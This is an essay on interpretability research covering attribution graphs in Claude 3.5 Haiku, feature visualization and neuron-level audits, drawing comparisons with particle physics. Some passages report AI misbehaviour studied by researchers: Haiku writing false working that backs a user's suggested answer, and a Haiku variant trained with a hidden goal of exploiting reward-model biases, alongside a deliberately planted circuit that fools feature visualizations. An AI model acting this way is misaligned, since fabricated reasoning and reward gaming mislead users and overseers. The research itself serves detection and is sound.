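A researcher studying a language model can run a prompt, change a few activations and run it again, whereas Blas Cabrera could not rerun the afternoon of 14 February 1982 with his coil held still. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two papers that use such reruns to test attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

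In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a similar sentence from its training data. The answer is the same either way, so they examined the computation between the prompt and the answer.

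### How to draw the graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts one token at a time. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token with many neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons would be hard to read.

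Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs with features instead of neurons. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. An active feature then adds fixed patterns of numbers, scaled by its strength, to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Training adjusts the features to make this quantity as small as possible:

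(squared error in the imitated MLP outputs) + λ × (penalty for active features)

The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the imitation less accurate. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active per token. Its imitation had a normalized error of 21.7%.

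A replacement model, which runs with the transcoder in place of the original model's MLPs, is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues used to develop the method, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of test cases, after they had removed the easiest tokens from the test.

To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy so that it matches the original. They run the prompt through the original model and record its attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The copy uses these patterns instead of computing its own. At every layer and token, the researchers also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's imitation. The corrected copy, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original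 on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would guarantee it even with a bad transcoder.

The nodes of the attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most probable output tokens. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product:

A = a × w

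Here a is the activation of the source feature on this prompt, and w is the total weight of the connections from the source to the target. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The edge between them is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If a "state" feature adds 0.4 and an error term subtracts 0.2, the total input to the "Texas" feature is 1.7, and the feature activates if its threshold is below 1.7. On a prompt that does not activate the "Dallas" feature, the same edge is zero, so each graph is specific to its prompt.

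Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all possible paths and removes the least influential nodes. Typically, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the graph then explains 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a setting that pruned less left 236.

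The researchers label each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. They then group features with similar roles into "supernodes". The "Texas" supernode, for example, contains several narrower features, such as one for law and government in Texas. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. They leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense. The published Dallas diagram, with its six groups, therefore depends partly on human judgement.

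### From Dallas to Austin

The finished graph contains these paths:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to name a capital.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the probability of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin" features.
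- A shortcut runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

In this graph, the two-step route and a shortcut operate side by side. But the graph describes the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about Haiku and test it with interventions on Haiku itself.

They first inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to minus two times their original values. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Haiku then named capitals of other states, with a probability of 34% for Albany and 33% for Sacramento. When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku stopped naming capitals. The two groups evidently contribute different things to the answer.

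A more demanding test was to exchange the state. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but Haiku answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the probabilities:

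| Features put in place of "Texas" | City in the prompt that supplied them | Strength | Haiku's top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | Dallas | – | Austin | 98% |
| California | Oakland | ×2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | ×2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | ×8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | ×8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | ×8 | Constantinople | 93% |

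Sacramento was not among the answers listed for the original prompt, the least likely of which had a probability of 0.1%. The swap raised its probability from about 0.1% at most to 97%. If Haiku had relied only on the shortcut from Dallas, replacing the "Texas" features should have left "Austin" as the answer. General damage to the network might have removed "Austin", but it would have been very unlikely to produce the correct capital for each of five different places.

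Lindsey and colleagues pushed the "Texas" features well below zero, rather than just removing them, and amplified the replacements. Interventions this strong show that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much of the original 98% came from that route and how much from the shortcut. Places that are not US states needed four times the strength, and the researchers suggest that those features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

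### What an intervention adds to a picture

Lindsey and colleagues kept the prompt the same, changed one step of the computation and observed a different answer. No photograph of a particle has this kind of support. Anderson could calculate what a proton would have done in his cloud chamber, but he could not turn his positron into a proton and photograph it again.

The Dallas experiment combines the detail of a picture with the manipulation that Galison's logic physicists found lacking in film, so it does not belong entirely to either tradition.

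Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions. This left them less room to adjust their explanation afterwards, much as the predicted mass of the omega-minus left the Brookhaven team less room to adjust theirs.

Ameisen and colleagues usually tried each intervention over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. This resembles the "tuning on the signal" that worried members of CDF. The concern is weaker for the Dallas swaps, where the evidence includes both which capital Haiku named and how probable the answer became.

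Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues' technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any feature before that layer changes exactly as the graph predicts, whatever the original model would have done. Changes in later features can differ from the prediction, so the researchers give the most weight to the model's final output.

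An addition problem in *Circuit Tracing* shows how precise the predictions are. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the size of the sum but did not reliably predict the new digit.

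Ameisen and colleagues also checked the method more broadly by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graphs with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical orderings. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. A graph may therefore be unreliable about long chains of influence even when it is right about short ones.

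### What the graphs leave out

The most serious omission comes from fixing the attention patterns. A graph shows the information that attention layers carry between tokens, but not why they carry it. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt", and Haiku predicted "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, that the attention layers attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Older methods had already explained this mechanism in simpler models, so Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graph could count as a step backwards here.

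The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph connects its answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Working by hand, the researchers found three "correct answer" features and used interventions to show that they mattered, but could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

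Error terms can also hide the mechanism. Haiku refused a malware request written in jumbled spelling and capitals, and Ameisen and colleagues wanted to trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. Almost all the nodes on those words were error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation, so the researchers could trace the refusal no further.

Physicists faced a similar gap with neutral particles, but the Brookhaven team used the conservation of energy and momentum to identify the unseen kaon. An error term measures exactly how much the transcoder failed to reproduce, but researchers have no such law for identifying what it missed.

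A graph also contains only active features, although an inactive one may explain the behaviour. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why Haiku makes something up about a person, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented Michael Batkin. This works when researchers already suspect what to compare, but there are millions of inactive features to search through.

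Some of a graph's structure depends on the instrument. Ameisen and colleagues used two kinds of transcoder to draw graphs for the same analogy about capital cities. With a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to all later layers, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long. With a per-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to only one layer, it was 3.7 steps. For an analogy involving Copenhagen, the per-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven steps, all "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may leave out steps that the model takes, so the number of steps in a graph is weak evidence about the number in the model.

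Finally, people can misread the features. The researchers checked their labels on addition problems by running every pair of numbers, and found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for vaguer subjects, such as the many kinds of refusal.

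### Three claims that one graph might support

A graph like the one for Dallas might support any of three claims:

- The mechanism operated on this prompt.
- The mechanism operates on similar prompts.
- The model generally works this way.

The Dallas graph and the swaps together are good evidence that the two-step mechanism operated on the Dallas prompt, but they do not show that it was the only mechanism or even the main one. Lindsey and colleagues report several paths operating in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated.

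There is less evidence about similar prompts. The five swaps required features from five other prompts, each with its own intermediate place, so the mechanism probably extends to those prompts. But the researchers chose all six prompts, which have almost the same wording. Researchers cannot easily compare graphs for sentences that differ more, because the active features change even when the output is the same. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all twelve.

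In their study of rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a couplet, and its second line ended in "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Changing these features altered the last word, but only when the researchers made the change at the line break. This is strong evidence that Haiku planned that rhyme.

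"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems investigated. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words, and the researchers could not tell which. The Gargamelle physicists could correct their count of lone muons because they knew what share their scanners missed. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a transcoder misses planning that took place.

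Researchers can get beyond a single prompt by testing every input in a small set. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 addition problems for pairs of numbers between 0 and 99 and mapped which problems activated each feature. The features and connections followed a more general version of the pattern in the graph for 36 + 59. This supports a claim about how Haiku adds numbers below 100, but few subjects have a complete list of cases this short.

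Researchers can also use a graph to predict how the model will behave on new prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku cannot calculate that cosine directly. Its written working gave the cosine as about 0.8, but the graph indicated that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. If so, a different suggested answer should lead to different working. When the researchers changed the suggestion to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku gave the suggested answer each time. On a similar problem that Haiku could solve, with a square root instead of the cosine, it gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested. This test did not need access to activations, so it did not depend on the transcoder being accurate.

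The same experiment shows the risk of generalizing about the model from a single graph. Haiku wrote the digit 8 at the same point in three different answers. In one it had computed a square root, in another it had worked backwards from the user's answer, and in the third it seemed to be guessing. A researcher who had seen only one of the three graphs would have had no reason to expect the others.

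A second example is a version of Haiku with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained it to satisfy the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Lindsey and colleagues found features for these biases and drew graphs for several of the resulting habits. One habit was to end a poem with a verse about the poem itself. When they inhibited the bias features, the probability of such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. Another habit was to recommend chocolate in recipes, even for soup. The bias features contributed only weakly to this habit. Most of the influence came from separate paths that training had apparently built for chocolate in particular, so two habits that look alike from the outside depended on largely different mechanisms.

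Lindsey and colleagues supplemented the graphs with a count for the main bias feature. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, and in 1 of 100 when they presented the same questions and statements without the conversation format. This count supports a general claim about when the feature is active, which no single graph could do, but it doesn't show what the feature does each time.

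Lindsey and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write in the introduction that Haiku "routinely" reasons through several steps internally. A few paragraphs later, they describe their examples as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it. This more cautious description fits the Dallas example better.

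### Which prompts to show

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this share is hard to quantify precisely. They describe the published examples as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of the tools.

This is more candid than many accounts of golden events, but readers cannot calculate a rate from it as they could from Blackett's totals. "About a quarter" is the researchers' impression of how often a graph was useful, and it depends on which prompts they thought to try and what they found satisfying.

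Readable graphs alone don't show how common a mechanism is. Suppose researchers try 100 prompts of one kind, get readable graphs for 25 and find a certain mechanism in 20 of those. Its prevalence among the 100 prompts could be as low as 20%, if none of the other 75 use it, or as high as 95%, if all of them do. Assuming that the other 75 resemble the readable ones would be risky. The method fails when the important computation happens in attention or when unusual text produces large errors, so the unreadable prompts may well involve different mechanisms.

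Selection does not undermine the evidence about Dallas, because the swaps changed the answer on that prompt however many others the researchers discarded. They also say they tried to run the validation experiments only after choosing each example. Lindsey and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it to early microscopy, where the discoveries an instrument made possible were the best measure of its value. That is a good reason to explore with a new instrument, but examples chosen for their clarity cannot show how common such cases are.

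### Graphs of other models

Outside researchers cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on Haiku because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can draw similar graphs for open models with circuit-tracer, a free software library described in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. The library computes a graph for any model with a trained transcoder and lets users set features to new values and see how the output changes.

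*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer to study open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (adjustable values). Computing a graph took a few seconds for the smallest model and a minute or two for the largest, so it is practical to compute many of them. Planning appeared as the models got larger, so evidence of planning in one model does not automatically apply to a smaller one.

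*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen set for testing whether models plan rhymes. The features must predict the word before the model writes it, and they must have a causal effect on the word. A model can fail a test with conditions like these. In an open-ended search for instructive graphs, a failure may only lead the researcher to try another prompt.

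Much of the other follow-up work extends the method or makes it easier to use. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes clustering features automatically, which would reduce manual grouping. It would also make the groups more consistent across prompts, although consistent groups can still have the wrong labels. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model that takes in both images and text, but human experts still work out the final circuit.

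*CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, cites a replication by the interpretability company Goodfire on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Such tests are useful because researchers know the right answer in advance and can check the method's result against it. Blackett's photographs of ordinary collisions were useful for the same reason.

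*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and reports how well two findings from one model carried over to two others. The first is that the main influence shifts from the text part of the network to the image part as the picture takes shape. The second is that, when used to correct the colours a model tends to give certain objects, features chosen with the help of attribution graphs succeeded more often, and destroyed the object less often, than features chosen because they were active at the same time.

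Both findings held in FLUX.1[dev], a close relative of the original model. Results in SD3.5-medium, a model from a different family, went in the same direction but were less clear-cut. There, the shift from text to image was only half complete at a late stage of generation, and changing the features chosen from the graphs still destroyed a third of the objects.

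## Feature visualizations and the case for striking pictures

Interpretability researchers had striking pictures long before they had attribution graphs. By 2009 some were making feature visualizations to find out what a single unit of a vision network responds to. A unit is either one neuron or a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. Researchers use an attribution graph to describe one run of a model, but they use a single feature visualization to make a much broader claim about what a unit responds to in general.

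### Activation maximization

Researchers usually make feature visualizations by activation maximization. A researcher picks a unit and starts with an image of random noise. For every pixel, a program calculates whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the unit's activation. It then changes all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats both steps hundreds of times. The network's weights stay the same.

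Without further limits, this tends to produce something close to static, which activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add a penalty for unnatural images. The program looks for the image x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a number that is larger for less natural images, and λ sets the balance between the two.

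Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ measured from mid-grey, and a unit has the activation 3x₁ − 2x₂. With no penalty, the program would brighten the first pixel and darken the second without limit. With R = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 0.5, the activation minus λR is largest at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −2. Doubling λ halves both values, so in this example the penalty sets the contrast of a pattern that comes from the unit.

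In practice, it is hard to separate what a feature visualization shows about the network from what the method adds. The penalties used in optimizing the image usually discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so they favour smooth shapes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) also describes shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly between optimization steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Other researchers had a second network, trained on photographs, generate the image. The results look more realistic, but a viewer can't easily tell how much of the realism came from the generator.

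### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The best-supported early example comes from InceptionV1, a Google network from 2014 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. One of its layers contains ten units that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, offered seven kinds of evidence that these units really are curve detectors:

- Activation maximization reliably produced images of curves.
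- The photographs that activated a unit most strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Those that activated it moderately mostly contained less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
- The units responded to artificial drawings of curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, its activation faded and the unit for the next angle became active.
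- The weights leading into each unit amount to a recognizable method of finding a curve. Detectors for simpler lines and curves raise the unit's activation if they lie along the arc, and lower it if they point the wrong way.
- Later units that draw on the curve detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles.
- The researchers set weights by hand, following their own explanation, and obtained units that behaved much like the trained ones.

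Only the first of these relies on a feature visualization. A bias towards smooth arcs in activation maximization could have produced the pictures of curves, but it could not have affected which photographs activated the units or made the weights match. The evidence is therefore secure in Staley's sense, because the claim would still be supported if any one method failed. Olah and colleagues accepted that the units might occasionally respond to something else, as long as such cases were rare or weak.

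They had also picked an unusually clear case. The ten curve detectors make up about 2% of the layer's 480 units. The seven arguments don't show whether researchers could understand the other units equally well.

### Patterns too complex to be noise

Few units have been studied this closely, and researchers often have little more than a picture. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn defended giving such pictures a central place. They argue that interpretability is too young to know which hypotheses to test, so a single number may track the wrong thing, however carefully it is measured. A rich picture can suggest hypotheses nobody had considered.

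To decide whether such an observation is real, they look for a "signal of structure", a pattern that cannot come from the measurement or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody understands it yet. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance. In a significance test, the researcher checks whether chance could explain the result that a particular hypothesis predicts. With the signal of structure, the researcher has predicted nothing, but sees a pattern too elaborate for chance to be a serious explanation.

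Their first example is Robert Hooke, who saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. A faulty lens can distort an image, but it would not produce rows of cells. The second is DeepDream, a Google program from 2015 that alters an image to strengthen whatever a network detects in it, and often fills the picture with animals and buildings. The third is the pattern of weights between the curve detectors of InceptionV1. They say that people might argue about what the pattern means, but "there's clearly something there".

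Olah and Jermyn think examples like these are convincing even if they are cherry-picked. Hooke's cells would be real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull things and left them out. If noise would produce an equally detailed pattern once in a trillion tries, a researcher who looked at 1,000 units and published only the best one would have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting such a pattern from noise. No one can calculate the chance that noise would produce a picture of cells, though, so the viewer has to judge it, much as physicists judge the background to a golden event. Detail matters here for the same reason it made the omega-minus photograph more convincing than Cabrera's chart.

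The comparison with particle physics is partly their own. Their reading list recommends Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and they mention early atomic physics and "visualizing particles in cloud chambers" among the things to look for in it. They conclude from such cases that a science often starts with qualitative observations, which then make counting possible: "Once you recognize cells, you can count them." In Galison's account of physics, however, the counters of the logic tradition developed alongside the cloud chamber and competed with it.

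Olah and Jermyn also warn that the structure can come from somewhere else. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. Some methods produce sharp, detailed maps mostly because the original image was detailed. Olah and Jermyn say a researcher has to consider every possible source of the pattern before relying on structure as a signal.

A visualization that starts from noise does better on this test than one that starts from a photograph, as some DeepDream images did. But smooth shapes may still come from the penalty, and when a second network generates the images, almost anything in them may come from that network.

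### How a picture can mislead

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) were much more worried about the appeal of pictures. They argue that a vivid graphic gives viewers a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. A researcher who inspects pictures by eye may unintentionally pick the ones that suit a favoured idea, or read that idea into an ambiguous one, as in a Rorschach test. They want researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

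Saliency maps were their clearest case of failure. Adebayo and colleagues had tested several methods in 2018 by replacing all of a network's trained weights with random ones. Many of the maps hardly changed, even though this erased everything the network had learned in training. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, also produced very similar maps. People find edges meaningful, so the maps had looked like sensible explanations. The randomized network served as a null model, and the maps failed because the supposed finding appeared there too.

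Leavitt and Morcos object instead that a feature visualization encourages three assumptions about the unit it depicts: that the picture represents how the unit usually behaves, that the unit does one well-defined job, and that the unit is typical of the network. An example from Ferenc Huszár shows how the first can be false. Suppose a unit responds more strongly the more probable an image is as a sample of static. If each pixel varies independently around mid-grey, the most probable image is plain grey, so activation maximization will produce a grey square. But real static doesn't look like that. In a sample with 10,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1, the distance from plain grey (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, measured from mid-grey) is almost always between 98 and 102, while for the grey square it is 0. The picture correctly shows which image activates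 the unit most, but it doesn't show what the images that normally activate it look like.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* that someone could cause such a failure on purpose. They gave a vision network a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during activation maximization. The network still handles photographs normally, because the altered unit responds to them as it did before. When the input is artificial, the unit responds to something else the researchers chose, so its visualization shows an unrelated picture. This works because activation maximization starts from noise and may never pass through anything resembling a photograph.

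Ordinary training does not insert such a circuit, so the experiment shows only that a misleading visualization is possible. Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks and found that visualizations and photographs of the same class produced quite different activations over much of the network. They also argued mathematically that no one can predict a unit's response to other inputs from its maximum alone, unless they already know a good deal about the unit.

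None of this refutes the signal of structure, because the picture from the altered network has real structure that comes from inside the network. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the picture that the unit responds to the same thing in photographs.

### Can people use the pictures?

If a visualization explains a unit, it should help people predict what the unit will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021). Participants saw reference images for a unit, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

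Participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with feature visualizations as references, and 92 ± 2% of the time with a simple baseline, ordinary photographs that activated the unit. The visualizations were informative, but less so than examples taken from the data.

The task was also easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. Later in 2021, many of the same researchers published a harder task in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered different parts of a photograph with a patch, and participants had to predict which version would activate the unit more.

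| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Feature visualizations | 68 ± 4% |
| Other references, such as photographs from the dataset | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 3% |

Guessing inflates these percentages. If a person knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. By this simple model, participants knew the answer in 64% of trials with visualizations in the first experiment. In the second, they knew it in 36% of trials with visualizations and 20% without, so seeing the pictures helped in about one trial in six. Participants could answer some questions without references because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the background.

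*Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine vision models using more than 130,000 human responses on 767 units. People found none of the newer models easier to predict than InceptionV1. The study was a step towards the logic tradition, since it measured how well people could predict a large sample of units instead of showing a few good ones.

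### A real pattern with the wrong explanation

Olah and Jermyn's argument supports the claim that a pattern exists. What the pattern does in the network is a separate question, and a well-known picture from *Zoom In* shows how much the two answers can differ.

The picture showed a unit for cars in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs. Olah and Cammarata found this circuit in 2019 and took it as a sign of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features on the same ones. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog units and that later units would recover it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata says this was a mistake. The connections are real, but no later unit uses that combination. He also says it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw, and that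 as far as he knows nobody has published a second.

This is much like the monopole candidate, except that the car circuit convinced people. Cammarata counts it among the examples that persuaded much of the field, himself included, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. If they do, individual neurons are a poor unit of explanation, which is one reason researchers train transcoders and similar networks to replace them. Losing this example does not refute superposition, because researchers had other grounds for it. For instance, Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in 2022 in small networks built for the purpose.

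Cammarata has a more ordinary explanation for the confusing units in InceptionV1. He thinks the network's design prevented its later layers from learning properly. When he retrained it with modern improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser units, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds.

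Cammarata's result is hard to reconcile with that of Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who tested newer designs and found no improvement, but the two studies measured different things. Cammarata studied a network closely and judged whether he could understand its neurons, while their participants saw a handful of images and had to make a prediction. His networks might be easier to understand only for an expert with good tools. Running the same prediction task on his retrained networks would help to show whether this is so.

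### From chosen neurons to a share of all neurons

Cammarata's essay makes its larger claim about language models. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both positive and negative activations has two. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4% or so.

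Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used a language model to write explanations of neurons, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definition of success have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on any one of them.

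The 90% figure comes from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits. Its precision depends on how many neurons the auditors examined and how they chose them. For a random sample of 100 neurons, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, and for 1,000 it would be about 2. If the auditors instead examined neurons that somebody had found interesting, the margin of error could not be calculated.

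A bigger source of uncertainty is what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and regards the later uses as offshoots of the first. Another neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Someone who counts the weak activations will find more jobs than someone who ignores them. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

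Leavitt and Morcos's complaint about falsifiability applies here. A determined auditor can find some connection between almost any two uses of a neuron, so a rule that accepts related offshoots needs a limit. One possible test is to watch neurons during training, since recursive generalization implies that each new use should grow out of an existing one. Cammarata says he has seen this happen everywhere he has looked. He describes the 90% as a rough pointer, and kept a number in the essay because early reviewers "felt unanchored" without one.

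Other researchers disagreed about how much the essay had established. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims…* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to the report, Cammarata now thinks a famous InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape that the two have in common. Someone could have a short label for most neurons and still understand very little of how they work together, so Hilton's figure does not directly contradict Cammarata's.

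### Looking at what a neuron contributes

A neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects may still have the same effect on the output each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore looked at both what activates each neuron and how it affects the output.

In a language model, each neuron adds the following to the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer:

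activation × w

Here w is a list of numbers that is the same for every input, so the neuron can push the total only in the direction of w or in the opposite direction. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active when the text concerns either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or John the Evangelist, to whom the fourth Gospel is attributed. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated functions.

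Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their result does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two percentages measure different things. A neuron could add one concept in one context and an unrelated one, with the opposite sign, in another, so that it contributed two concepts but never both at once.

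They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still interpret the changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports mixed practical results. Neurons chosen by their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

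Two weeks earlier, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire had published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. They traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest.

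Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
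- The agents wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is a form of activation maximization that uses words instead of pixels, except that the description is written first and the test can show it to be wrong. The judge's 95% accuracy is weaker evidence if the neuron is rarely active. If the neuron is active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages, then in 100,000 passages it would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. Only about 2% of its choices would be right. The simulation is stronger evidence because it uses the description to replace part of the computation.

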